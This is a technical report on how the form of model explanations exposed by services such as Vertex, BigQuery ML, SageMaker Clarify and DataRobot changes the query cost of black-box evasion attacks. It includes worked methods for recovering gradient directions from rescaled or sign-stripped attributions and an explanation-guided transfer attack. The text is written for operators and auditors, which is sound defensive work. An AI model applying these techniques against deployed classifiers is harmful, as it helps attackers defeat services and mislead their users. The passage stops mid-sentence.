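# How the form of exposed model explanations affects black-box adversarial attacks

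## Black-box attacks and the explanations a service returns

Some machine-learning services, such as Google's Vertex Explainable AI, return an explanation with each prediction to show users which parts of the input drove the result. According to Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings*, a user who requests an explanation of an image classification gets the predicted class and an overlay on the image marking the pixels or regions that contributed to the prediction. Researchers call this overlay a saliency map. It is based on an attribution, a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to the model's output. In a photograph, the features are pixel values. In Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, the features of a model that predicts the length of a bike ride are weather readings and past ride data.

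Users of the overlay do not see the whole list. By default it shows only positive attributions, the ones that pushed the model towards its answer, though the operator can switch it to negative ones or to both. In a 2024 version of the software library, Google Cloud also set the overlay to leave out scores below the 62nd percentile and above the 99.9th. Choices like these fix the explanation form, meaning the version of the attribution that reaches the user: signed, magnitude-only, rescaled, clipped, ranked or coarsened. (The product itself is on its way out. Google Cloud deprecated it on March 16, 2026 and plans to shut down its interfaces a year later.)

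An attacker who wants a classifier to misread a picture has to learn which pixels to change and whether to make each one brighter or darker. Without an explanation, the attacker works this out from how the model's answer changes over thousands of trial inputs, whereas a single response that includes an explanation may give a score for every pixel. Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, found that the most revealing explanations cut the number of requests an attack needed by roughly a factor of ten.

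### The attack and its limits

An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time so that the model misclassifies it. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. Both must stay within a perturbation limit, which caps the size of the change. Without a limit, an attacker could change the classifier's answer by replacing a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. The cap usually applies either to the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) or to the L∞ norm (the largest change to any single feature). Quan and colleagues set an L2 limit of 1.25 in one test. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, that allows a change of about 0.003 per value, less than one step of an 8-bit colour channel.

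In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's parameters or gradients. Soft-label access returns class probabilities, so the attacker can see small changes, such as the probability of "dog" falling from 0.91 to 0.90. Hard-label access returns only the predicted class, so the attacker sees no change until the prediction changes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, regard hard-label access as more realistic because industrial systems and commercial services often withhold confidence scores.

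The query budget is the maximum number of requests the attacker may send. Each request takes time and money, so an attack that needs many of them can be impractical. An attack fails if it finds no valid adversarial example within the budget. A reported attack success rate therefore means little without the perturbation limit and the query budget.

### Estimating a gradient from queries alone

The attacker wants to estimate the gradient, the vector of rates at which the model's score changes with each input feature. For an image, the gradient's signs show which way to change each pixel, and its sizes show which pixels affect the score most. Researchers measure the quality of an estimate by its cosine similarity to the true gradient, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular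 and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

With soft-label access, the standard method goes as follows.

1. The attacker draws B random directions, each a list of n normally distributed numbers, where n is the number of input features. The distribution that supplies them is the search distribution.
2. For each direction u, the attacker sends two queries, one with the input nudged a small distance δ along u and one with it nudged the same distance the opposite way.
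3. The attacker subtracts the second score from the first. A large positive difference means that u raises the score, a large negative one that u lowers it, and a difference near zero that u has little to do with it.
4. The attacker multiplies each direction by its difference and averages the results.

In the notation of Quan and colleagues, lightly simplified, with f for the probability of the class under attack and x for the input:

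ĝ = (1 / 2δB) · Σᵢ [ f(x + δuᵢ) − f(x − δuᵢ) ] · uᵢ, for i = 1 to B

For small δ, the difference in brackets is close to 2δ times the dot product of uᵢ with the true gradient g. The average therefore weights each direction by how closely it aligns with g, and it approaches g as the number of draws grows.

Suppose a model has two features, the true gradient is (3, −4), and the attacker randomly draws the directions (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Their dot products with the gradient are 1 and −5.5, so the weighted directions are (1, 0.5) and (2.75, −5.5), and their average is (1.875, −2.5). This average points in exactly the same direction as the true gradient and is five-eighths as long. The estimate works partly because the two draws are perpendicular and equally long, but more fundamentally because two directions are enough to span a two-dimensional space.

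After making the estimate, the attacker moves the input a small step in the direction that lowers the predicted class's probability, brings it back within the perturbation limit if it has exceeded it, and repeats the process from the new point. The loop ends when the predicted class changes or the budget runs out.

Estimating the gradient this way takes many queries for images. A 224 by 224 colour image has n = 150,528 features, so ten random directions span only a ten-dimensional subspace, and nearly all of the gradient lies outside it. Quan and colleagues put the total variance of the estimate at (n + 1)|g|²/B, where |g| is the length of the gradient g. Their appendix does not derive the angle between the estimate and the gradient, but it can be approximated from the variance. The estimate has mean g, so its expected squared length is |g|² plus the variance, and its cosine with the gradient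 is about 1/√(1 + (n + 1)/B). When B is much smaller than n, this is close to √(B/n). For B = 10 and n = 150,528, the cosine is about 0.008.

| Input | Features (n) | Cosine after 20 queries (B = 10) | Queries for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with 20 columns | 20 | about 0.57 | about 14 |
| 32 by 32 colour image | 3,072 | 0.057 | about 2,050 |
| 224 by 224 colour image | 150,528 | 0.008 | about 100,000 |

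At a cosine of 0.008, a step lowers the score by about 1/120 as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient. Testing the features one at a time does not help either, because it takes two queries per feature, or 301,056 for a single gradient, and the gradient changes as soon as the input moves. For the 20-column table, however, the attacker can measure the whole gradient of a smooth model with 40 queries, so an explanation saves very few queries. Any benefit to the operator from withholding detail is therefore largest for high-dimensional inputs.

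These figures describe a blind search, so they understate what the best current attackers can do. An attack does not need a good estimate of the whole gradient. Liu and colleagues cite earlier results with SignHunter, a soft-label attack, in which the correct signs for the top 20 to 30 per cent of gradient entries were enough for success rates above 70 per cent on two standard image collections. The attacker can also search a smaller space. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so Liu and colleagues flip the sign of whole runs of pixels at once, which reduces about 150,000 dimensions to roughly 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000, depending on the block size. If the entire gradient lay within the smallest of those spaces, ten random directions would reach a cosine of about 0.04, which is still low but is five times what blind search achieves, and requires no explanation. A test that credits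 an explanation with a large saving should therefore use a strong attack as a baseline, as well as the blind one.

Under hard-label access, the attacker sees only the predicted class, so it has no scores to subtract. Quan and colleagues use a method from HopSkipJumpAttack, an earlier hard-label attack. The attacker starts from an image that the model already places in the target class and moves it towards the original until it is near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The attacker then tries random directions around that point and averages them, weighting each by +1 if the trial lands in the target class and −1 if it does not. Each direction takes one query instead of two, but the reply shows only whether the trial landed in the target class. Far from the boundary, every trial gives the same reply and the average is only noise, so the attacker has to use further queries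 to stay close to the boundary.

An explanation changes this accounting because it can put more values in one response. For a classification request, a hard-label reply holds one label, a soft-label reply holds one probability per class, and a full attribution holds n scores. If those scores track the gradient, even loosely, they can give the search a direction that would take thousands of queries to find with random draws.

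### Attribution methods

How closely the scores track the gradient depends first on the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the main families of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and argue that each method measures something slightly different, so two methods can disagree about the same prediction without either being wrong.

The simplest method returns the gradient itself, either with its signs or as absolute values. A signed gradient is what the attacker is trying to estimate, though the service may differentiate a different output from the one the attacker would choose. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many copies of the input, each with random noise added, which gives a cleaner explanation. Sarpong and Commey note that the signed average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, and that averaging absolute values loses this property.

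Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline, often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each entry by the difference between the input and the baseline at that feature. The scores add up to the change in the model's output between the two points. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, evaluated at the input (1, 1). The scores are (½, ½) with a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0). The gradient at that input is (1, 1) in both cases, so the first explanation points in the same direction as the gradient, while the second has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with it.

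Guided Backprop computes the gradient backward through the network as usual but discards negative signals at the rectifier units, which pass on positive values and block the rest. The resulting maps look crisp but depend surprisingly little on the model. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which replacing the network's weights with random values left the maps visually similar. Grad-CAM produces coarser maps. It weights each feature map of a late convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together, and enlarges the sum to the size of the image. The user sees a soft blob over a region, without pixel-level detail.

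The general versions of LIME and SHAP need no gradients. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to them. The coefficients of this simple model are the explanation. For images, LIME normally switches whole patches on and off, so every pixel in a patch receives the same score. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It treats features as players and credits each with its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join. An exact calculation for n features needs up to 2ⁿ evaluations and becomes infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practical versions sample feature subsets. Quan and colleagues tested the other six methods but not SHAP.

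### The threat model

Quan and colleagues study an attacker who, unlike an ordinary black-box attacker, receives the explanation method's output along with the model's prediction for each submitted input. The attacker cannot see the weights or compute gradients from them. The prediction may be given as probabilities or only a label, so the threat model covers both soft-label and hard-label access. One of their three attacks also assumes that the attacker knows which attribution method the service runs.

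Google's service closely fits this description. Users send Google Cloud an "explain" request instead of the usual "predict" request, and Google Cloud's *Method* page for that request shows a single response with a list of predictions and a list of explanations. The public documentation names only three attribution methods, so it is a mild assumption that the attacker knows the method.

The service lets callers change some explanation settings, which the threat model does not allow. A caller cannot change the attribution method but can ask for explanations of the top five classes instead of the top one, raise the number of computation steps and supply a different baseline. If a service returns numerical scores from integrated gradients, an attacker could choose a baseline that differs from the input by the same tiny amount at every feature. Each score would then be that amount times the local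 slope, so the scores would be proportional to the gradient. This follows from the formula for integrated gradients, but Quan and colleagues did not test it. It suggests that an operator should consider which settings callers control as well as the format of the explanations.

A separate line of research studies attacks on the explanations themselves. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe both evasion and attacks on explanations in one notation. Evasion makes a small change to the input to change the prediction, whereas an attack on an explanation makes a small change that alters the explanation but leaves the prediction roughly the same. For example, the classifier still predicts "dog", but the map highlights the wrong part of the picture. The purpose is to mislead whoever reads the map, such as an auditor. Google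 warns in its documentation that attributions are open to this kind of attack. Quan and colleagues call such work orthogonal to their own, and it is not the subject here.

The distinction matters when choosing a defence, because defending against one problem can worsen the other. Defences against falsified explanations aim to keep the map faithful to the model, but a map that is faithful to the gradient also helps an evasion attacker most.

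## What each form of attribution reveals and how an attacker recognises it

Before a service sends an attribution to a user, it can drop the signs, change the scale, move the zero point or leave out most of the features. These changes hinder an attacker to different degrees, because the attacker mainly needs the direction of the gradient and can usually do without its length.

A model with four features makes the differences easy to calculate. Its score is

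f = 3a − 2b + c + 0d

and its decision flips when the score falls to 0. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1) the score is 2. The model is linear, so its gradient is (3, −2, 1, 0) everywhere. With a baseline of (0, 0, 0, 0), every feature lies exactly 1 above its baseline, and both integrated gradients and exact Shapley values return those same four numbers. The raw attribution is therefore the gradient itself, and anything the attacker loses is due to the form.

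### The same attribution in seven forms

- A signed attribution keeps positive and negative values: (3, −2, 1, 0). Quan and colleagues call it the "true explanation".
- A magnitude-only attribution gives absolute values: (3, 2, 1, 0). Quan and colleagues note that absolute values can make a cleaner picture.
- An attribution divided by a constant keeps its signs but changes its scale. Dividing by the largest magnitude gives (1, −0.67, 0.33, 0). The service may use one constant for every response or work out a new one each time, for example from the sum or the length of the list.
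- A min-max rescaled attribution runs from 0 to 1. The service subtracts the lowest score from every entry and divides by the range, which gives (1, 0, 0.6, 0.4).
- A positive-only attribution replaces negative scores with zero: (3, 0, 1, 0).
- A ranked or top-k attribution covers only the k most important features, usually those with the largest absolute scores. With k = 1, the user learns that a scored 3. A stricter version gives the order of the features and no scores.
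- A coarse attribution replaces the scores with a few levels, such as plus, minus and zero, or gives one score to a whole group of features.

The table assumes that the attacker takes the displayed numbers at face value, treats missing features as zero, and moves the input in a straight line against those numbers. It shows how closely that line follows the gradient and how far the input must move before the decision flips. The figures were calculated for this report from an invented model and are not experimental results.

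| Form | Displayed for (a, b, c, d) | Cosine with the gradient | L2 distance to the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | (3, −2, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.535 |
| Divided by the largest magnitude | (1, −0.67, 0.33, 0) | 1.00 | 0.535 |
| Top two features with signs | (3, −2, –, –) | 0.964 | 0.555 |
| Coarse: signs only | (+, −, +, 0) | 0.926 | 0.577 |
| Positive-only | (3, 0, 1, 0) | 0.845 | 0.632 |
| Top feature with its sign | (3, –, –, –) | 0.802 | 0.667 |
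| Min-max rescaled | (1, 0, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.780 | 0.685 |
| Magnitude-only | (3, 2, 1, 0) | 0.429 | 1.247 |
| Coarse: averaged over the groups {a, b} and {c, d} | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.267 | 2.000 |

With a perturbation limit of 0.6, the attacker succeeds using the first four forms and fails with the rest. The magnitude-only direction is poor because it lowers b, which raises the score. A random direction in four dimensions, with its sign chosen to lower the score, has an average cosine of 0.424, so the direction given by the absolute values is hardly better than chance. The absolute values still show that a matters most and d does not matter, which an attacker can use to decide where to search.

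Coarse explanations include both one of the most revealing forms in the table and the least revealing one. Giving only the signs loses very little information, while averaging over groups loses a lot here because the effects of a and b partly cancel. An operator who plans to coarsen explanations therefore has to specify whether the coarsening applies to the values or to the features.

The results for larger inputs depend on how the scores are distributed. Let P be the sum of the squared positive scores and N the sum of the squared negative ones. If the raw attribution equals the gradient, the positive-only form has a cosine of √(P/(P + N)) with the gradient, and the magnitude-only form has a cosine of (P − N)/(P + N). In the example, P is 10 and N is 4. In an image where P and N are equal, these cosines are 0.71 and 0, so hiding the negative scores protects far less than hiding all the signs.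 For a top-k list with signs, the cosine is the square root of the listed features' share of P + N. Five pixels that together hold 1 per cent of the total would give 0.1.

The ordering also depends on the perturbation limit. Under an L∞ limit, the best attack on a linear model changes every feature by the full allowance, so only the signs of the scores matter. The example flips at a change of 0.333 per feature, whether the attacker has the signed scores or just the signs. An attacker who acts on the positive-only form needs 0.5, and one who treats the magnitudes as positive scores needs 1.

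A linear model is also an extreme case, because a single signed response exposes all its weights. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on model secrecy and data privacy, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) cite a result by Milli and colleagues that one query for the input gradient identifies these weights. An attacker who holds the gradient (3, −2, 1, 0) could calculate the best change to any other input without sending another query. Oksuz and colleagues therefore object to using the label "black-box" on its own, since it is applied both to services that return only a class and to services that return a full gradient.

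### Undoing a rescaling

Dividing the scores by a positive constant leaves their signs and ratios unchanged, so the direction is the same and the cosine stays at 1.00. Quan and colleagues scale the explanation to length 1 before using it as a search direction, so their attack would gain nothing from the original scale.

The constant does have to be positive. A service that divides by the sum of the attribution scores reverses every sign when that sum is negative, which happens when the model's output is lower for the input than for the baseline. An attacker who follows the reversed scores moves the wrong way, but can discover the mistake with one query.

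Min-max scaling moves the zero point as well as changing the scale. The displayed list (1, 0, 0.6, 0.4) has no negative entries, so the attacker cannot see directly which scores were negative. But if the attacker knows that the model ignores d, they can infer that d's true score is zero and that its displayed value of 0.4 marks zero on the new scale. Subtracting 0.4 from each entry gives (0.6, −0.4, 0.2, 0), which is the signed attribution divided by 5, so the cosine returns to 1.00.

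An attacker can often create such a marker. Sarpong and Commey list a property called missingness, which means that a feature equal to its baseline value receives a score of zero. Integrated gradients has this property because it multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, any black pixel scores zero and can serve as the marker, and the attacker can blacken a pixel if the picture has no black ones. This does not work for a plain gradient, which can be large at a black pixel, so the attacker needs a feature that the model ignores.

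Even without a marker, the attacker can guess that the scores average zero and subtract the displayed mean. In the example, the mean is 0.5, and subtracting it gives (0.5, −0.5, 0.1, −0.1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the true scores. This step matters more for images, where a few extreme pixels can set the range. If the true scores average zero and the lowest is five standard deviations below the mean, the rescaled map has a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with them. Subtracting the mean raises it to 1. A test of only the unprocessed map would therefore greatly overestimate the protection.

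To restore the scale, the attacker can use completeness, the property that such scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. In the example, that difference is 2. After the attacker subtracts 0.4, the displayed scores add up to only 0.4, so the service must have divided by 5, and multiplying by 5 gives back (3, −2, 1, 0). The method fails when the difference is zero and is unreliable when it is very small.

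Some services let users calculate what the attribution scores should sum to. Google Cloud's *Improving explanations* lists two fields that accompany each attribution on Vertex, one for the model's output on the input and one for its output on the baseline. The difference between these outputs is the expected sum. A third field gives the approximation error, which indicates how far to trust the attribution. For integrated gradients, this error comes from comparing the actual sum of the scores with the expected sum.

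If the scores have a known sum, an attacker can also calculate the combined score of the features that a top-k list leaves out. In an example on its blog, Google Cloud explains a predicted tip of about 11.077 against a baseline prediction of 6.184. The scores must add up to the difference, 4.893. The feature for the total amount contributes about 2.540, so all the other features together contribute 2.353. If the service ranks features by absolute value, no unlisted score can be larger in magnitude than the smallest listed one.

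With few features, an attacker may even be able to recover missing signs from the sum. If the attacker receives (3, 2, 1, 0) and knows that the signed scores add up to 2, only one of the eight possible sign combinations fits, 3 − 2 + 1. A table with 20 columns has about a million combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly, but an image has far too many to check. The attacker would also need the magnitudes on their original scale, enough decimal places and an attribution method that satisfies completeness exactly, or several combinations may fit. Quan and colleagues did not test this attack, but an operator who replaces scores with their absolute values in a small table should not publish the sum alongside them.

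An attacker who knows only the direction has to send queries to find out how far to move the input. One who also knows the scale can calculate the distance from the original scores and the current output of 2, which gives 2/√14, or about 0.535. For a nonlinear model this is only an estimate, and it gets worse the further the input moves.

### When the sign of a score and the sign of the slope differ

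In the example, every feature is above its baseline, so a positive score means that raising the feature raises the model's output. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the feature's value minus its baseline. If the feature is below its baseline, this difference is negative, so the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope.

If the baseline value of a is 2 instead of 0, the difference for a is −1 and its attribution is 3 × (−1) = −3, even though raising a still raises the score. The full attribution becomes (−3, −2, 1, 0), with a cosine of −0.286 to the gradient. An attacker who moved the input against this attribution would push the score up, away from the flip. Dividing each entry by its difference from the baseline recovers the gradient, (3, −2, 1, 0).

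Google Cloud says the baseline for image models can be black, white, grey or random. No pixel can be darker than a black baseline, so every nonzero attribution has the same sign as the average slope. A white baseline reverses all of these signs because no pixel can be brighter, while a grey baseline reverses them only for pixels darker than the baseline. XRAI, Google Cloud's region-based method, combines a black and a white baseline in its first step, so no single sign rule applies to its scores. An attacker who does not know the baseline can change a few features slightly and compare the change in the output with the displayed signs.

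A feature's difference from the baseline also affects the size of its score. *Code examples*, an Amazon Web Services page about its SageMaker Clarify tool, gives scores of −0.0043, −0.0054, 0.0079 and −0.0026 for the input record (1, 2, 3, 4) and a baseline of all zeros. The third feature has the largest score, but dividing each score by the feature's difference from its baseline gives −0.0043, −0.0027, 0.0026 and −0.0007 per unit, so the first feature has the steepest average effect. If the model were linear, the unadjusted scores would have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the gradient.

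The same four scores add up to −0.0044, so dividing by the sum would reverse every sign. The prediction is 0.0006, so by completeness the prediction for the all-zero record is about 0.0050. An attacker who suspected a baseline of zeros could check by querying that record.

The sign of an attribution also depends on which output it explains. SageMaker Clarify returns one value per class for each feature. BigQuery ML, Google's tool for running models inside a database, returns attributions only for the predicted label. In a two-class model, features that support one label count against the other, so an attacker should expect BigQuery ML's signs to reverse when the predicted label changes, even though the model's slopes have barely changed.

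### What commercial services return

The product documentation of Google, Amazon and DataRobot mostly describes signed scores or shortened versions of them.

On Vertex, tabular models return a score for each feature and the two outputs that determine the sum of the scores. For positive-only image overlays, the default percentile limits leave at most 38 per cent of the pixels, or about 19,000 in a 224 by 224 map, and drop the 50 or so strongest. The default style outlines regions, and the operator has to change the setting to show individual pixels, according to Google Cloud's reference pages. If the operator shows both signs, integrated gradients maps mark positive areas in green and negative ones in pink. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* says the negative setting highlights areas that do not lead to the model's current prediction. An attacker with both the positive and negative maps of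 an image could combine them into a signed map. That map would still have only one colour per pixel, while the attacker can change three values per pixel in a colour image.

BigQuery ML uses the top-k form. According to Google Cloud's *The ML.EXPLAIN_PREDICT function*, a query returns the five features with the largest absolute attributions by default. The query can set a different number, and any number above the feature count returns every feature, so the limit of five restricts only people who cannot write the query themselves. The absolute value affects only the ranking, and the scores keep their signs. Each row also contains the baseline value and the raw prediction value.

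SageMaker Clarify returns a signed score for every feature, calculated with Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs. For text, the scores apply to words. In AWS's example, the sentence "This is a good product" receives a prediction of 0.977, with "good" contributing 0.125 and the other four words between −0.018 and 0.033. An attacker can't change a word by a small step along a gradient, but would know from these scores which word to replace first.

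Operators can limit SageMaker explanations to predictions above a threshold, such as 0.8 in AWS's example. However, AWS's *Invoke the endpoint* explains that a caller can send the same parameter with a request and override the endpoint's configured value. The threshold therefore saves computation but does not stop a caller with direct access from getting explanations for other predictions. The same page describes the attributions as "probability values", but AWS's own samples contain negative numbers, which cannot be probabilities, so an auditor should check actual responses as well as the documentation.

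DataRobot, which sells a platform for building and running models, uses a coarse form of attribution. According to DataRobot's *Prediction Explanations for deployments*, the caller sets the maximum number of explanations in a request. The default method, XEMP, gives a qualitative indicator of each feature's effect and considers only the 50 features with the greatest overall impact. SHAP explanations are available only if the operator has enabled them in advance. The indicators are symbols such as +++, ++ and +, and DataRobot's *XEMP qualitative strength* notes that the boundaries between them depend on how many features the model has. The Japanese edition of that page, DataRobot's *XEMPの質的強度*, adds that in a model with many features, any normalised score above 0.2 appears as +++, so features with scores of 0.21 and 0.9 can look the same. Trivial effects appear as three greyed-out symbols,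 which still show the direction of the effect.

| Service | Default content of a response | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex, tabular models | A score per feature, with the outputs for the input and the baseline | Signed, with a known sum |
| Vertex, image overlays | Outlined regions of positive attribution between two percentiles | Positive-only and clipped |
| BigQuery ML | Five features with their scores, the baseline value and the prediction | Top-k with signs |
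| SageMaker Clarify | A Kernel SHAP score per feature and class | Signed |
| DataRobot with XEMP | A requested number of features with plus or minus symbols | Ranked and coarse, with signs |

None of these defaults is magnitude-only, one of the two forms that Quan and colleagues tested, but an operator can take absolute values before showing an explanation to customers. With BigQuery ML and SageMaker, the direct caller will often be the operator's own application, so outsiders see only what the application passes on. An audit has to examine what reaches the outside user, including response fields that the screen does not display. For instance, DataRobot's symbols conceal the exact strengths only if the response does not also include a numerical score.

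### Recognising the form

Quan and colleagues state that an attacker can identify the form of attribution by inspecting the returned explanations, and can choose an attack accordingly. Their experiments don't test this, because they gave each attack the form it was designed for. They also considered only signed and magnitude-only attributions. A signed map of a photograph is easy to recognise because it will almost certainly contain negative numbers, but short lists and processed maps are harder to identify.

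An auditor can test the claim by collecting responses to varied inputs, repeating some requests exactly, and looking for the patterns below. Several of them are visible only across responses, because a single list can't show whether its minimum, maximum or sum is the same in every response.

| Pattern | Likely form | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative values | Signed, possibly divided by a constant | Scores stretched to the range −1 to 1, where 0 on the display is not a true zero |
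| The same minimum and maximum in every response | Min-max rescaled | Magnitude-only or positive-only scores divided by their maximum, if at least one score is zero |
| A constant sum or length | Divided by the sum or the length | Raw scores for predictions that are all about equally confident, or attention weights |
| Many exact zeros | Positive-only, clipped or top-k | Features that equal their baseline, or that the model ignores |
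| A constant number of nonzero entries | Top-k | Percentile clipping on images of one size |
| Blocky maps | Coarse, with one score per region | An attribution method that works on regions to begin with |
| Different scores for identical requests | A method that uses random sampling | Noise that the operator adds on purpose |

When there are few features, the absence of negative values is weak evidence that the signs have been removed. If each of four scores were independently as likely to be positive as negative, one response in 16 would have no negative values. With 20 features, it would be about one in a million. Real scores are not independent, so the auditor should include inputs that the model scores below the baseline. By completeness, the raw signed scores for each of these inputs must include at least one negative number.

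Scores that always add up to about 1 may be raw, or the service may have divided them by their sum. Raw scores for a probability add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, so each sum is close to 1 if the baseline prediction is near 0 and the model is about 99 per cent sure of every test image. To tell which, the auditor needs an input the model is less sure about. If the model predicts a probability of 0.6, raw scores add up to about 0.6, while scores divided by their sum still add up to 1.

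Attention weights, which some neural networks use to weight parts of their input and some developers show as explanations, also have a constant sum. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) studies attention weights normalised by a softmax function, which makes them positive with a sum of 1. They can look like absolute values divided by their sum, but there are no signed attributions behind them for an attacker to recover.

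Magnitude-only, positive-only and min-max displays contain no negative numbers. If the service returns a score or a probability, an attacker can tell them apart by making small changes to the input. In the example, raising b from 1 to 1.1 lowers the score from 2 to 1.8, so the slope for b is negative. A magnitude-only display gives b a large value, 2, while the other two give it zero. To distinguish those two, the attacker raises d, which does not change the score. A positive-only display gives d zero, but a min-max display gives it 0.4. A feature with no effect that ranks above a feature with a strong effect is evidence that the zero point has been moved.

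An attacker with hard-label access can identify the form of attribution by watching the explanation instead of the score, if a feature can cross its baseline. Setting b to 0.1 makes its signed attribution −0.2, and setting b to −0.1 makes it 0.2. A magnitude-only display shows 0.2 both times, and a positive-only display shows 0 and then 0.2. The test suits features such as temperatures or account balances. A pixel can cross a grey baseline but cannot go below a black one.

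An attacker can detect scaling by changing one input and checking whether the other inputs' attributions change. Raising a from 1 to 1.1 changes its own raw attribution from 3 to 3.3 and leaves the other raw scores unchanged. If the service divides by the largest magnitude, a stays at 1 while b and c shrink by the same factor. If it uses min-max scaling, the displayed value of d drops from 0.4 to 0.377, although the model ignores d. In a nonlinear model the other raw scores change as well, so the attacker has to look across many entries for a common factor, or a common factor and offset.

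The attacker can test whether an exact zero is real by moving that feature away from its baseline. A black pixel under a black baseline should gain a score when it is made lighter, if the model responds to it. If the score stays at zero while the output changes, the zero probably hides a negative or low-ranking score. The attacker can distinguish top-k from percentile clipping by sending images of different sizes, if the service returns maps at those sizes. A top-k list keeps the same number of entries at every size, while a clipped map keeps roughly the same share of the total.

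An attacker can use the edges of a blocky map to infer how it was produced. LIME patches and XRAI regions usually follow the outlines of objects, because both methods commonly start by dividing the image into segments. A regular grid suggests that the service averaged a finer map, and smooth blobs suggest Grad-CAM. The distinction matters for the attack because averaging hides finer signs that the service has already calculated, whereas a region-based method may never have calculated a useful score for each pixel.

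Variation between repeats of the same query is good evidence of sampling, but a sampled explanation can also be identical each time if the operator stores answers or fixes the seed, the starting value for the random number generator. AWS's *ClarifyShapConfig* tells operators to set a seed if they want a deterministic SHAP result. Vertex's sampled Shapley method estimates scores from random orderings of the features, and Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for forecasting* warns that attributions can change dramatically when the operator increases the number of orderings. If repeats vary independently, an attacker can average them. Sarpong and Commey give the variance of an estimate from sampled orderings as inversely proportional to their number, so averaging four independent responses halves the typical error.

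A list of scores that is the same for every input may be a global explanation. Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview* distinguishes local attributions from global ones, which show each feature's overall influence, often by combining scores over a whole dataset. The list could also be the plain gradient of a linear model, which does not vary with the input. If the global method combines absolute values, its scores cannot be negative, so negative entries would point to the linear model.

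Each of these tests needs an input change large enough to have a measurable effect but small enough not to alter the model's local behaviour. When the service rounds its probabilities, the effect of changing a single pixel may disappear, so an attacker would change a group of pixels together. In tree-based models, a small change often has no effect until it crosses a threshold. In neural networks, the attribution can be less stable than the prediction. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite earlier work showing that small input perturbations can drastically change attribution maps, so one surprising response is not enough to identify the form of attribution. The auditor should repeat the test with several features, inputs and step sizes.

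A signed attribution may not follow the gradient, even when the attacker has recognised it as signed. Quan and colleagues choose between their two attacks on signed scores according to whether it does, but do not describe how an attacker without access to the gradient could tell. With soft-label access, the attacker can measure the slope along the attribution with one pair of queries and compare it with the typical slope along random directions, which takes a few more pairs. In n dimensions, the typical random slope is the length of the gradient divided by √n, which is about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. An attribution whose cosine with the gradient is only 0.1 would therefore have a slope about 39 times the typical random one, which a dozen or so queries would be enough to detect.

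## Attacks that use signed attributions

An attacker can use signed scores in two ways. If the scores approximate the gradient well, the attacker can use them directly to guide the search, which Quan and colleagues call the Explanation-Guided Transfer Attack. If they approximate it poorly, the attacker can train a separate model to produce the same explanations as the target and then use that model's gradients. Quan and colleagues call this the Explanation-Guided Surrogate Model Attack.

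### The transfer attack

The transfer attack changes one line of the blind search. The attacker scales the explanation e to length 1 and mixes it into every random direction u:

u_b = √λ · u + √(1 − λ) · e

The rest of the procedure stays the same. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much of each direction is random. At λ = 1 the attack is a blind search, and at λ = 0 every trial moves straight along the explanation. Quan and colleagues fixed λ at 0.9, which seems to give the explanation a small role.

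It can be enough, because the explanation is the same in every trial while the noise differs. If u also has length 1, each direction contains 0.316 of the explanation and 0.949 of noise. If e points along the gradient, nearly all of the measured slope comes from e, so every direction gets about the same weight. When ten directions are averaged, the noise partly cancels and shrinks by a factor of √10, to 0.300, but the explanation stays at 0.316. The estimate therefore has a cosine of 0.316/√(0.316² + 0.300²), or about 0.73, with the gradient. Blind search reaches a cosine of 0.008 with the same 20 queries on a 224 by 224 colour image. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) proves a general formula for directions of length 1, which also gives 0.73.

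A service gains nothing by reversing every sign. The measured differences would turn negative, and multiplying a reversed direction by a negative difference restores the original direction. Only errors in individual signs or sizes hurt the attacker.

When a hard-label attack starts its search exactly on the decision boundary, the attacker can learn whether to move along the explanation or against it, but not how closely it matches the gradient. Each trial counts only as +1 or −1, and the slope along a random noise direction is typically only about 1/400 of the gradient's length. Even an explanation with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient therefore pushes almost every trial to the same side.

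### Bias and variance

In their appendix, Quan and colleagues analyse the attack with much longer noise. Every entry of u has a variance of 1, so u is about 388 long for a 224 by 224 colour image, while e still has length 1. Over many draws, the estimate averages out at λg + (1 − λ)(g·e)e, where g is the gradient and g·e is its dot product with the explanation. The published bias is the squared distance between that average and g:

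bias = (1 − λ)² |g|² (1 − cos²θ)

Here θ is the angle between the explanation and the gradient. The bias is zero if they point the same way and largest if they are perpendicular. Extra directions do not reduce the bias, because averaging over them removes only random error.

In exchange for this bias, the attacker gets an estimate that varies less from one set of draws to the next. Quan and colleagues use the fall in total variance to measure what an explanation is worth, and they give the variance for B directions as:

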